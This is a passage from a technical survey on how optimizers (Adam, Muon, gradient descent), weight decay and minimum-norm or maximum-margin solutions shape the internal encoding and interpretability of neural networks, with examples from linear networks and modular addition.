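A rough calculation suggests that AdamW's cap rarely matters in practice. With the common weight decay setting λ = 0.1, the cap on each weight is 10. Suppose the learning rate η is 0.0003 and a weight's gradients are pure noise, so its steps have random signs. Weight decay then balances the noise when the weight's typical size is √(η/(2λ)), or about 0.04, which is far below the cap.

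The same calculation weakens the claim that weight decay removes unused parts of a network. In plain gradient descent, weight decay keeps a useless weight close to zero if the gradient noise is small. Adam scales even small noise up to full-size steps, as long as it is well above ε, so the weight keeps fluctuating, with a typical size of around 0.04. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training reduces these fluctuations but also slows the decay. At η = 0.0003, weight decay alone takes about 23,000 steps to halve a weight.

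Weight decay still removes imbalances caused by rescaling. For a product ab of two positive weights, sign steps change a and b by the same amount, so they preserve a − b instead of a² − b². Decoupled decay halves a − b in the same 23,000 steps.

### A rotation test for optimizers

In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) tests whether optimizers respect the rotation symmetry of a pair of linear layers. The test identically trains two networks that initially differ only by a rotation of the hidden signals. An optimizer passes if the two networks still compute the same function after every step.

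When the hidden signals rotate by Q, the gradient G of a factor becomes GQ. An optimizer that uses only the current gradient passes if its update Φ rotates in the same way, Φ(GQ) = Φ(G)Q. Singh shows, adapting an earlier theorem, that this holds exactly when

Φ(G) = H(GGᵀ)G

for some matrix function H. The rotation cancels in GGᵀ, so H cannot depend on it. For steepest descent, it is enough that rotations leave the norm unchanged. This is true of the Euclidean and spectral norms, which depend only on singular values, but not of the largest-entry norm. Gradient descent and Muon therefore pass, and Adam fails. Weight decay shrinks all entries equally and doesn't affect the outcome.

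Singh then compared nine optimizers on recovering a 40 by 40 matrix of rank 3 from 462 random measurements, twice the number of free parameters in such a matrix. The two factors were wide enough for their product to have any rank. Training started from weights of about 0.001, used no weight decay and continued until the loss fell below 10^(−7). The recovery error is the norm of the difference between the recovered and true matrices, divided by the norm of the true matrix, so a matrix of zeros would have an error of 1. Scalar-Adam is a version of Adam that uses one shared v for all weights.

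| Optimizer | Passes the test | Recovery error | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | yes | 0.00 | 3.0 |
| Gradient descent | yes | 0.13 | 4.5 |
| Scalar-Adam | yes | 0.20 | 5.4 |
| Shampoo | yes | 0.29 | 7.0 |
| Lion | no | 0.42 | 10.6 |
| Signum | no | 0.45 | 7.8 |
| RMSProp | no | 0.53 | 12.8 |
| Adafactor | no | 0.54 | 10.7 |
| Adam | no | 0.57 | 14.4 |

All nine fit the measurements, so they differ in which solution they found. These figures use the best learning rate for each optimizer, but tuning doesn't explain Adam's result, because its error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 at five learning rates spanning a factor of 100.

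Adam's failure on the test explains only part of its error. Singh also tried a version that shares v along each row of a factor, which passes the test but still gives different rows different step sizes. This version had an error of 0.46, closing about 30% of the gap between Adam and scalar-Adam. Singh attributes the rest of the gap to the unequal step sizes. Adam gives weak coordinates large steps, which weakens gradient descent's tendency to fit large singular values first.

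### Exceptions to the pattern

The test checks whether equivalent starts stay equivalent, which doesn't determine the rank of the result. Signum, which takes the sign of a running average of the gradient, fails the test, yet it recovered the matrix almost exactly when Singh lowered its learning rate over 60,000 steps instead of 20,000. This worked only with large steps and an exactly low-rank target.

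Shampoo, which rescales gradients with matrices built from past gradients, passes the test. But with its damping constant untuned, it did worse than Adam at four of five larger matrix sizes. Muon's near-perfect result also depended on a large learning rate. At the two smallest rates tested, its errors were 0.92 and 0.75.

The other relevant property is how fast an optimizer grows small singular values relative to large ones. Gradient descent fitted the earlier targets of 4, 2 and 1 in that order. In Singh's idealized model of Muon, the square root of each singular value grows at the same constant rate until it reaches its target, so Muon fits the target of 1 first and the target of 4 last.

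Muon's equal growth rates helped it recover the target when the target had rank exactly 3. When more than about 4% of the target's squared norm lay outside its three main directions, gradient descent recovered the target better than Muon did. Real data usually have such a remainder, so Muon's score in the table is not good evidence of a low-rank bias on real tasks.

Singh also filled in missing entries of four hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths at each pixel. Even with very small steps, Adam reached a different matrix from gradient descent. Adam's matrix had a higher effective rank on three of the images and a lower one on the fourth, and neither optimizer predicted the missing entries consistently better.

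### Equivalent starts in attention heads

The query and key matrices of an attention head have the same rotation symmetry. Singh trained two copies of a small transformer on the same data for addition modulo 47. The copies initially computed the same function but differed by a random rotation between each head's query and key matrices. After one step of Adam, their outputs differed by about 10,000 times as much as rounding error would explain. At the end of training, the copies had similar accuracy, but the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%.

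With ordinary gradient descent or scalar-Adam, the copies stayed together except for rounding errors. The copies trained with Muon drifted apart later in training, but so did two Muon runs whose starting weights differed by only about one part in ten million. Singh therefore attributes the drift to numerical instability.

Adam also learned higher-rank changes to the query–key products. Their average effective rank was 17.1, compared with 14.2 for scalar-Adam and 12.3 for gradient descent with momentum. All three reached only about 40% accuracy on unseen sums, so these figures come from networks that had not fully learned modular addition.

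Passing the test has a drawback for readability. If the initial weights are independent Gaussians with equal variance, every rotation of a head's query–key signals is equally likely at the start, and an optimizer that passes the test keeps them equally likely throughout training. Gradient descent therefore can't systematically align features with single coordinates of those signals, even if it finds a low-rank product. Adam could, because its steps depend on the choice of coordinate axes.

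### Privileged bases in transformers

A basis is privileged if its coordinates are more meaningful than random directions. Unlike a layer of ReLU neurons, the residual stream has no activation function that singles out its coordinates, so if they are privileged, something else in the architecture or training must be the cause.

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, looked for this in 12 language models. They recorded the residual streams of pairs of models on 627 sentences and matched each coordinate in one model to the most similar coordinate in the other. On held-out sentences, the matched coordinates had an average correlation of 0.27. After a random rotation of one model's coordinates, the average fell to 0.25. The difference is small, but it had the same sign in all 12 comparisons.

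The coordinates also matched linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, slightly better than random directions did. A linear readout of these properties relied on fewer of the original coordinates than of randomly rotated ones. However, the best rotation that de Varda and colleagues found gave much higher correlations than the original coordinates. Most of the structure they measured therefore lies in directions that mix many coordinates.

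In checkpoints of the Pythia models, the advantage over random rotations grew from about 0.003 at the start of training to 0.014 at the end, so training produces most of it. De Varda and colleagues suggest Adam as one possible cause, but they did not compare optimizers. In their account, a coordinate of the residual stream that receives most of its input from a few neurons may come to respond to the same things as those neurons.

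There is more direct evidence that Adam causes outliers, which are coordinates of the residual stream with extremely large values. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduces OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before computing Adam's averages, and reports that this effectively eliminates the outliers. *S2D* (2026) cites related work in which the outliers disappeared without loss of performance, and concludes that they are artifacts of the optimizer. So a coordinate can stand out because of how Adam scales its steps, without representing anything that someone interpreting the network would want to find.

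So far, the benefit for readability looks small. Adam lets features line up with coordinates, but the measured alignment is weak, and Singh's experiments suggest that a reader may have more directions to examine. The largest-entry norm doesn't explain the alignment, since it favored the rotated encoding in the example above.

### What weight decay does in large models

Weight decay could help language models by keeping their weights small or by changing how training proceeds. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, separate these two effects by tracking the effective learning rate, η/‖W‖, which is the learning rate divided by the norm of a weight matrix W. Adam's steps are roughly the same size however large W is, so they change a large matrix proportionally less. This relative change matters more than the absolute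 change because transformers normalize the signals between layers.

Liu and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model with a weight decay of 0.1. They then trained it again without weight decay, adjusting η at each step so that η/‖W‖ matched the first run. The two loss curves differed by only 0.0048 on average, less than the 0.011 to 0.016 they saw between runs with different random seeds. In another experiment, they let the weights grow faster late in training than under weight decay, and the final loss was lower. Small weights were therefore not useful in themselves, at least for the training loss.

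The match depends on the architecture. Removing the normalization of queries and keys roughly doubled the discrepancy between matched runs. Also freezing the adjustable scale factors in the other normalization layers raised the discrepancy to 0.018, even though this change makes the network less sensitive to the size of its weights, so the mechanism is still unclear.

In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) tested the claim that weight decay also stabilizes training, using plain gradient descent on small image networks. They measured sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss. With learning rate η, sharpness typically rises until it hovers near 2/η, where steps begin to overshoot. Weight decay slowed this rise and, in convolutional networks, also damped the oscillations around 2/η.

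In a fully connected network trained with learning rate η = 0.02, a weight decay of 0.02 made the sharpness settle at about 80. If the penalty only added its own curvature to the loss, the sharpness would have settled at 99.98. Training still overshot and oscillated, so it was not stable in the usual sense, despite the lower sharpness.

The best strength of weight decay also depends on how long training lasts. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) finds that a weight decay of 0.5 beats 0.1 in short runs but loses this advantage in the longest run, on 16.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

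Weight decay may still change the encoding. Liu and colleagues limit their claim to the loss and note that runs with the same loss curve may have different weights and representations. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* reports that stronger weight decay made it easier for a linear classifier to read the sentiment or topic of a text from a model's hidden activity. This suggests that the features are more accessible, but a linear classifier can combine all coordinates, and its success does not show how the network computes the features.

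The effect of weight decay on rank depends strongly on the value used. In OLMo models with a billion parameters, the usual value of 0.1 left the attention products near full rank. A value of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query–key products but barely affected the value–output products. At 20 training tokens per parameter, validation loss was lowest with a weight decay between 0.5 and 1.0, depending on the model. At 140 tokens per parameter, a value of 0.1 gave a lower loss than 0.3 or 1.0. Developers who train for that long and tune weight decay only for pretraining loss would therefore tend to choose a value too low to reduce the rank much.

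## How much of the encoding a minimum-norm solution fixes

Braun and colleagues study two-layer linear networks, which compute W₂W₁x, and work out exactly how much of the encoding would be determined if training reached the smallest weights that fit the data. Their results apply to any optimizer because they describe the solutions rather than how training reaches them.

### Four classes of solutions

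Let the columns of X be the training inputs, and let the loss be squared error. If the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers, every local minimum of the loss is also a global one. Braun and colleagues divide the weights at these minima into four classes:

- General solutions are all pairs W₁ and W₂ that reach the lowest possible training error.
- Least-squares solutions are the general solutions with the smallest overall function, measured by ‖W₂W₁‖².
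- Minimum representation-norm solutions are the general solutions with the smallest ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², which adds the hidden activity on the training inputs to the outgoing weights.
- Minimum weight-norm solutions are the general solutions with the smallest ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², the quantity that weight decay penalizes.

A network with two inputs, one hidden neuron and one output shows the differences. It computes a(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), and its only training example is the input (2, 0) with target 2. The network fits this example whenever aw₁ = 1.

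| Class | a | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | any nonzero value | 1/a | any value |
| Least-squares | any nonzero value | 1/a | 0 |
| Minimum representation norm | √2 | 1/√2 | any value |
| Minimum weight norm | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last two rows, a and w₁ can also both be negative.

Every minimum weight-norm solution is also a least-squares solution, but a minimum representation-norm solution may not be, because x₂ is zero in the training data and so w₂ has no effect on the hidden activity on that data. The two minimum-norm classes are the same when the inputs are whitened, so that XXᵀ is the identity matrix.

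The choice of w₂ affects the network's output on new inputs. With a = √2 and w₂ = 5, the input (0, 1) produces an output of about 7, although fitting the training data required no response to x₂. The minimum-norm solution rules out such responses, but only along directions that never occur in the training inputs, so a behavior learned from a few rare examples can remain.

Training inputs can also vary in directions that don't affect the target. Suppose the target is x₁ and the inputs vary in both x₁ and x₂. One hidden neuron could compute x₁ + x₂ and another x₂, with the output layer subtracting the second from the first. The network still computes x₁, so it is a least-squares solution, but its squared weights sum to 5. The minimum is 2, and no network that reaches it represents x₂ in its hidden layer.

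### The formula for the smallest weights

Let USVᵀ be the singular value decomposition of the least-squares function, keeping only the r nonzero singular values. Every minimum weight-norm solution then has the form

W₁ = R√S Vᵀ and W₂ = U√S Rᵀ.

In the first layer, Vᵀ measures how much of the input lies along each of the r directions the function uses. √S multiplies each measurement by the square root of its singular value, and R distributes the results over the hidden neurons. In the second layer, Rᵀ recovers these results from the hidden neurons, √S multiplies each by the same square root again so that the total scaling equals the singular value, and U turns each one into a pattern of outputs.

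R can be any matrix with orthonormal columns, meaning that RᵀR is the identity matrix. The encoding behind the nuclear-norm identity, which gives each singular direction its own neuron, is one of infinitely many choices.

The formula follows from a balance between the layers. For a tiny matrix E, changing W₁ to (I + E)W₁ and W₂ to W₂(I − E) leaves the product W₂W₁ unchanged to first order. The sum of squared weights changes by twice the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of

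E(W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂).

At a minimum of the norm, this must be zero for every E, so W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂, the same balance that gradient flow keeps when it starts near zero. Both layers therefore have singular values √S and use the same hidden directions, the columns of R.

### Stretching and rotating the hidden signals

The identity map on two numbers shows what the smallest weights leave open. Let W₁ = Q and W₂ = Q⁻¹ for any invertible 2 by 2 matrix Q with singular values s₁ and s₂. The sum of squared weights is

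s₁² + 1/s₁² + s₂² + 1/s₂².

Since s² + 1/s² is at least 2 and equals 2 only at s = 1, the total is 4 when Q is a reflection or a rotation by any angle, and larger for every other Q. Stretching one direction by a factor of 10 gives a total of 100 + 0.01 + 1 + 1 = 102.01.

Mild distortions add very little to the sum of squares. Stretching one direction by 10% raises it from 4 to about 4.04. The increase is also proportional to the direction's singular value. If the function multiplied one of the two numbers by 0.01 instead of 1, stretching that number's hidden signal by a factor of 10 would add about 0.98 instead of 98.01. A network close to the minimum can therefore still badly distort its weakest signals.

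With more neurons, R can spread the same signals more widely. In a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, two neurons could carry x₁ and x₂ using four nonzero weights, or every neuron could carry a different mixture of the two using 4,000 nonzero weights. The sum of the squared weights is 4 in both cases.

### Similarities become unique, but neurons stay arbitrary

To measure which inputs produce similar hidden activity, one can take the dot product of the activity vectors for every pair of inputs. If H = W₁X is the hidden activity on the training inputs, these dot products form the similarity matrix HᵀH. For a minimum weight-norm solution,

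HᵀH = XᵀV√S RᵀR √S VᵀX = XᵀVSVᵀX.

The rotation cancels because RᵀR is the identity, so all minimum weight-norm solutions for the same data have the same similarity matrix. Minimum representation-norm solutions also share a similarity matrix, but it is generally a different one. In the two larger classes, an arbitrary full-rank matrix Q replaces R. QᵀQ doesn't cancel, so the similarities can be almost anything.

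In the identity example, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have perpendicular hidden activity under every rotation. The matrix Q with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) maps them to (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose dot product is 1. Someone comparing the hidden activity would conclude that the network represents the two inputs as related, although its outputs for them are perpendicular.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, had already proved the uniqueness result for whitened inputs. They also trained four networks with 32 hidden neurons on four items in two categories, with one property shared by all the items, one for each category and one for each item. Two networks started from very small weights. Their neurons responded to different things, but their similarity matrices were nearly identical. The other two started from weights 5,000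 times larger and learned the same function, but both their neurons and their similarity matrices differed.

The shared similarity matrix reflects the categories. For this task, the formula gives a cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths) of 0.37 between items in the same category and 0.14 between items in different categories. Saxe and colleagues prove that, for whitened inputs, the outputs' similarity matrix is the square of the hidden layer's, so the hidden layer of a minimum-norm network makes the same distinctions as its outputs.

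A single neuron need not match any of these distinctions. Its incoming weights are a mixture of the singular directions, with coefficients from one row of R. A neuron might therefore combine the difference between the two categories with the difference between two items in the same category. In the experiment, the neurons did respond to such mixtures.

The uniqueness result is of limited use for reading a network, because the matrix XᵀVSVᵀX depends only on the function and the training inputs. Anyone who knows both could calculate it without looking at the weights. The result confirms that the hidden layer is organized around the task, but it doesn't show how the computation is divided among the neurons.

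Similar hidden activity across networks also isn't proof that their weights have small norm. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) solves another linear model, in which different networks' representations align perfectly, and attributes the alignment to entropy maximization.

Linear comparisons can be misleading as well. Braun and colleagues measured how well a linear regression could predict one network's hidden activity from another's. Its accuracy depended more on which classes the two solutions belonged to than on whether they computed the same function. The hidden activity of least-squares solutions predicted that of other networks well even when the functions differed, because it also carried irrelevant parts of the input. A close linear match may therefore show only that a hidden layer preserves most of its input.

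### Which kinds of noise constrain the hidden layer

Selecting networks for good performance on new inputs can't favor one encoding of a function over another. In a linear network, the error on any data set depends only on the product W₂W₁. Braun and colleagues prove that even the solutions with the lowest possible error on a second data set can have almost arbitrary hidden activity.

Robustness to noisy inputs has the same limitation. Adding independent noise of variance σ² to every input number raises the expected loss by (σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖², which depends only on the product W₂W₁. Least-squares solutions minimize this increase, but their similarities are not unique.

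Noise in the weights does constrain the hidden layer, because noise in W₁ reaches the output through W₂, and noise in W₂ multiplies the hidden activity. With suitably scaled noise in the two layers, the expected loss grows in proportion to ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², so it is lowest exactly for minimum representation-norm solutions.

In the identity example, suppose every weight receives independent noise of variance σ². Averaged over the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the expected squared error is

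σ²(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²) + 4σ⁴.

The last term is the same for every encoding with two hidden neurons. The first term is 4σ² for any rotation and 102.01σ² for the encoding with one direction stretched by a factor of 10. With whitened inputs like these, robustness to weight noise favors the same encodings as weight decay, and neither determines the rotation. With other inputs the two can differ, most clearly because robustness to weight noise does not constrain responses to unobserved directions.

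Braun and colleagues suggest that a pressure of this kind, such as regularization toward small weights, could explain why different networks, and perhaps brains, develop similar representations. They call it an inductive bias, not a general principle, so similar functions don't guarantee similar representations.

### Elephants in a digit classifier

The hidden layers of nonlinear networks also have a lot of freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons, starting from small weights, to classify handwritten digits from MNIST. The network's similarity matrix reflected the ten digit classes.

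They then recorded the activity of all 1,024 neurons on 1,024 training images, which gives a square grid of numbers. They used constrained optimization to change the weights until this grid looked like a picture of two elephants, while requiring the predicted class of every image in the training set to stay the same. The final network met this constraint.

The experiment shows how little the training labels determine the hidden layer. However, it constrained only the predicted classes on the training images, so the network's exact outputs could change, and so could its predictions on other images. It also didn't require small weights. The elephants are therefore evidence about solutions in general, not about the ones weight decay favors.

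In a second experiment, Braun and colleagues trained eight digit classifiers from small weights and rewrote each in four ways that kept its function exactly the same. They rescaled neurons, added idle ones, duplicated neurons and halved the outgoing weights, or changed incoming weights along input directions that never occur in the data, such as a pixel that is black in every image. The last change keeps the function the same on data that lacks those directions.

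Without noise, all versions had the same test error. Input noise harmed only the networks with changes along unused input directions. Weight noise did not affect those networks but harmed the other three types. Of those three, it harmed duplicated networks the least.

Weight noise harmed the duplicated networks only because their copies were unbalanced. If a neuron has incoming and outgoing weights of 1, two copies with incoming weights of 1 and outgoing weights of ½ have a sum of squares of 2.5, compared with 2 for the original. Balanced copies would also have a sum of 2. While the neuron is on, weight noise would, to leading order, affect them no more than it affects the original. Robustness to weight noise therefore gives no more protection against balanced duplication than weight decay does.

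### Undoing the leftover rotation

In a linear network, the leftover rotation R doesn't prevent anyone from understanding the function. A singular value decomposition of the product W₂W₁ gives U, S and V. Column i of R is W₁v_i/√σ_i, so applying Rᵀ to the hidden activity gives one signal for each singular direction. For a layer 1,000 neurons wide, this takes an ordinary computer about a second.

If several singular values are equal, the decomposition determines their directions only up to a rotation. This happens in the identity example, but nothing about that function favors x₁ and x₂ over x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. A minimum-norm linear network can therefore have a tangled encoding but never an obfuscated one, since an efficient procedure recovers the whole function.

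How much freedom remains in other networks depends on the components between the layers. Zhao and colleagues list the symmetries of common components. The table also shows which of these symmetries remain when the sum of squared weights is as small as possible, for layers without redundant neurons.

| Component | Changes that keep the function | Changes left at the smallest norm |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear layers | any invertible matrix between them | rotations and reflections |
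| Radial activation | rotations and reflections | rotations and reflections |
| ReLU | reordering and positive rescaling | reordering |
| Tanh | reordering and sign flips | reordering and sign flips |
| Softmax output | adding one vector to every row of weights | none |

A radial activation multiplies the whole hidden vector by a factor that depends on the vector's length, so the activation has no preferred coordinates. Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Weight decay removes this freedom by making the rows of weights sum to zero.

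Once the neurons in a ReLU layer are balanced, only their order can still vary, and reordering them doesn't make the network harder to read. This is the strongest support so far for the idea that small norm fixes the encoding. But the argument applies only to rewritings of a network without redundant neurons or deeper symmetries, and the neurons in such a network may already be mixtures.

Attention heads keep more of the rotational freedom because each contains two linear pairs, query with key and value with output, as *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) points out. But many language models, including the Qwen and LLaMA models that Bento and Seabra (2026) study in *GaugeQuant*, use rotary position embeddings, which restrict this freedom for queries and keys. These embeddings divide each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotate each pair by an angle that depends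 on the word's position. A rotation inserted between queries and keys then preserves the function only if it turns each coordinate pair within its own plane. In a 128-dimensional head, this reduces the number of free angles from 8,128 to 64. The value and output matrices keep all 8,128 because the embeddings don't affect them.

Someone interpreting an attention head can avoid the problem by working with the products of its paired matrices. With rotary embeddings, the query–key product also depends on the distance between the two positions, but they can still calculate it because the rotations are known.

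Bento and Seabra show that the leftover rotation can still matter for engineering. They wanted to store each weight in four bits, but rounding works badly when a few coordinates have extreme values. While training a 500-million-parameter Qwen model a little further, they learned rotations that shrink the largest coordinates. They applied these rotations to the value–output signals and to the outputs of the neurons in the fully connected layers. The rotation in the fully connected layers requires an extra multiplication when the model runs.

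In a small test, a model with the rotations had a perplexity of 16.8 after its weights were rounded to four bits, and a model with the same extra training but no rotations had 27.7. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Both models had a perplexity of 9.56 at full precision, so training had left the rotation far from the best choice for rounding. Nothing suggests that training produces a good rotation for readers either. The two aims conflict, because rounding works best when activity is spread evenly over the coordinates, while a reader would want each coordinate to carry as few signals as possible.

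### Why nonlinear networks have no complete classification

The linear case is solvable because the training error depends on the weights only through the product W₂W₁. In a ReLU network, which neurons are active depends on the input. The network is linear while the set of active neurons is fixed, but a layer of N neurons has up to 2^N such sets for each input. Changing the weights can change which neurons are active for an input, and this changes the equations that the weights must satisfy. Braun and colleagues therefore describe a full classification of nonlinear solutions as intractable even for two layers. They rely instead on known symmetries, which cover all global minima when one network learns to imitate another but may miss some in other settings.

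*Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026) completely answers the narrower question of when two deep ReLU networks compute the same function on a box of inputs. It translates each network into a formula of Łukasiewicz logic, in which truth values range continuously from 0 to 1. "Not x" is 1 − x, "x or y" is min(1, x + y), and "x and y" is max(0, x + y − 1). Apart from degenerate cases, two networks compute the same function exactly when one formula can be rewritten as the other in finitely many steps using the axioms of this logic, extended for networks with noninteger weights.

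The rules include symmetries that span three or more layers and that no sequence of single-layer changes can produce. They don't show which equivalent network has the smallest weights. A rewriting can add or remove neurons and whole layers, and some intermediate steps don't correspond to any network. The theorem also applies to networks that agree on every input in the box, while the four linear classes include all weights that fit a finite data set.

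One of the axioms shows how small norm and readability can conflict. In network terms, it describes two ways to find the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1:

y + ReLU(x − y) = x + ReLU(y − x).

The left side starts with y and adds the amount by which x exceeds it, and the right side does the reverse. Since y is never negative, a ReLU neuron can carry it unchanged. Each version then needs two neurons, and by the balancing rule its smallest sum of squared weights is 2(1 + √2), or about 4.83. A third encoding combines the two:

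½ReLU(x + y) + ½ReLU(x − y) + ½ReLU(y − x).

This adds half the sum of the two numbers to half their difference. It needs three neurons, but its smallest sum of squares is only 3√2, about 4.24. Weight decay therefore favors the mixture over either of the two simpler methods. All three are easy to read at this size, but in a larger network, a reader looking for one of the simpler methods might not recognize the mixture.

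## Tasks where the margin determines the features

For finding the larger of two numbers, a mixture had a smaller norm than either of two simple methods. For addition modulo a prime, by contrast, *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that in one type of network, every solution with the largest margin consists of neurons whose roles a reader can name. Researchers had already found similar neurons in trained networks, which makes this the best case for the argument that training bias produces readable weights.

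### Addition on a circle

Addition modulo p adds two numbers a and b, each from 0 to p − 1, and keeps the remainder after division by p. With p = 113, adding 100 and 50 gives 37. The transformer used earlier as the standard example of a readable encoding does this by rotation. It places a at the angle 2πka/p, where the frequency k is the number of turns around the circle as a goes from 0 to p, and does the same for b. Because a full turn leaves an angle unchanged, adding the two angles gives the angle of the remainder. The score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) is 1 for the right answer c and less for every other.

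A single frequency barely separates the right answer from the runner-up. When p = 113, the right answer scores 1 and the runner-up 0.998. Changing the frequency k only changes which wrong answer comes second. Combining frequencies helps because few wrong answers score well at all of them. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained this one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and found that it used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these five are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

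Several measurements support this reading of the transformer. For 433 of its 512 neurons, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in activity. The matrix from the neurons to the output scores is almost exactly rank 10, with two directions for each of the five frequencies. Removing any one of these frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%.

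### What the largest margin requires

Morwani and colleagues study a simpler network with one hidden layer, whose activation squares its input. Each neuron has three lists of p weights, u and v for the two inputs and w for the output, and the score of candidate c is

f_c(a, b) = Σ_j (u_j(a) + v_j(b))² w_j(c).

They measure the weights with the L2,3 norm. If r_j is the length of neuron j's three lists joined together, this norm is the cube root of Σ_j r_j³. The cube suits the squared activation because doubling all of a neuron's weights multiplies its output by eight. Splitting a neuron into equal copies that together give the same output doesn't change this norm, just as splitting a ReLU neuron doesn't change the sum of squares. With the squared activation, replacing one neuron with eight such copies would double the sum of squares.

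The theorem assumes at least 4(p − 1) neurons and training on all p² pairs. Every network with the largest margin then has two properties:

- Each neuron that is not zero uses a single frequency ζ, so that u(a) = λcos(2πζa/p + θ_u), with v and w of the same form and θ_u + θ_v = θ_w.
- Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron.

We can follow what such a neuron does. Write A, B and C for the angles inside its three cosines. Squaring gives

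(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½cos 2A + ½cos 2B + cos(A − B) + cos(A + B).

The outgoing weight multiplies this by cos C, and the last term becomes ½cos(A + B − C) + ½cos(A + B + C). The offsets θ cancel in A + B − C, which leaves the score from the rotation method. The other terms still depend on the offsets, so neurons with the same frequency and different offsets can cancel those terms.

Reading the hidden layer therefore takes some care even in this ideal case. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) point out in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* that only two fifths of the variation in the layer's activity depends on a + b alone. The rest comes from the terms that cancel in the output.

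### Proof by a certificate

The margin depends on the worst example, which makes it hard to maximize directly. Morwani and colleagues get around this by giving each example a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. A weighted average of the margins is never below the smallest margin. The largest average that any network of norm 1 can reach is therefore a ceiling on the margin, and a network whose worst example reaches the ceiling must be optimal. The weights on the examples then certify it. The proof has four steps:

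1. Give all pairs the same weight, since the task treats them alike.
2. In each margin, replace the best wrong answer with the average of all wrong answers. This never lowers the margin, and it turns the average margin into a sum with one term per neuron.
3. Find the neurons with the largest term for their size.
4. Combine such neurons into a network in which every pair has the same margin and all wrong answers tie. The averages then equal the worst cases, so the network reaches the ceiling.

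Step 3 produces the single frequencies. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of p weights as a sum of waves, and û(j) is the strength of frequency j in u. A neuron's term in the average is proportional to

Σ_{j≠0} û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j).

Each product multiplies three strengths, and the norm limits the sum of all the squared strengths. Splitting that sum equally between two frequencies multiplies every strength by 1/√2 and every product by 1/(2√2), so the two products add up to only 71% of the product from a single frequency.

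Any other network with the largest margin must reach the same ceiling, which requires all its neurons to be optimal in the sense of step 3 and all wrong answers to have the same score. Scoring the right answer high and all wrong answers equally low takes every frequency. For p = 113, the cosines of all 56 frequencies add up to 56 for the right answer and to −½ for every wrong one.

### The margin of a lookup table

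The task also has solutions without any of this structure. Morwani and colleagues construct a network that stores the addition table entry by entry, using two neurons for each pair of inputs (a, b). One neuron squares the sum of two indicators, "the first number is a" and "the second number is b", and the other squares their difference. The first square minus the second is four times the product of the indicators, which is zero except at that pair.

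The lookup table's margin at a fixed L2,3 norm is smaller than the maximum by a factor of √(p/2)·p/(p − 1), or about 7.6 for p = 113, even with the best balance between incoming and outgoing weights. The next table compares the lookup table with rotation networks that use their frequencies equally, with eight neurons per frequency.

| Solution for p = 113 | Neurons | Share of the largest margin |
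|---|---|---|
| All 56 frequencies | 448 | 100% |
| Frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | 40 | 48% |
| One frequency | 8 | 0.15% |
| Lookup table | 25,538 | 13% |

The first and last rows encode the same function. When scaled to the same margin, they give the same probabilities for every pair, but the lookup table has about twice the norm. The second premise of the argument from training bias therefore holds here, and the gap in norm grows with p.

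However, a small norm can favor the lookup table over the rotation method. The lookup table has a far larger margin than a rotation network with one frequency, which uses only eight neurons and is the easiest of the four to read.

### Comparison with trained networks

The theorem describes optimal weights. An earlier result connects it to training by showing that the best solutions of the penalized loss approach the largest margin as the penalty shrinks to zero. Gradient descent could still stop elsewhere, so Morwani and colleagues trained networks with 500 neurons on addition modulo 71 and measured how much of each neuron's squared Fourier strength lay in its strongest frequency. With squared activations and an L2,3 penalty, the share was almost exactly 1 and the margin approached the theoretical maximum. With ReLU and an ordinary penalty on squared weights, the share was around 0.9. In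 both cases the neurons were spread almost evenly over all frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues' transformer used only five frequencies, which would give about half of the largest margin in the theorem's network. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan found that every frequency carried useful signal in their networks with one hidden layer, whereas a transformer trained modulo 113 used only 7 to 13 of the 56 frequencies when it reached 50% accuracy on new pairs. One possible reason is that all neurons in a transformer get the numbers from one shared table of embeddings. Adding a frequency to that table takes extra weights, but more neurons can use an existing frequency without extra weights in the table. The theorem's network has no shared table, so the theorem does not explain how many frequencies a transformer uses.

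The same method of proof works for related tasks. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to sums of k numbers, assuming at least 2^(2k−2)·(p − 1) neurons, a requirement that quadruples with each extra number. Morwani and colleagues apply the method to the composition of permutations, where group representations replace frequencies, and to the parity of k relevant bits among n. The neurons in their parity network raise their input to the power k. In a maximum-margin solution, each neuron gives the irrelevant bits zero weight and the relevant bits weights of equal size.

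### Circuit efficiency

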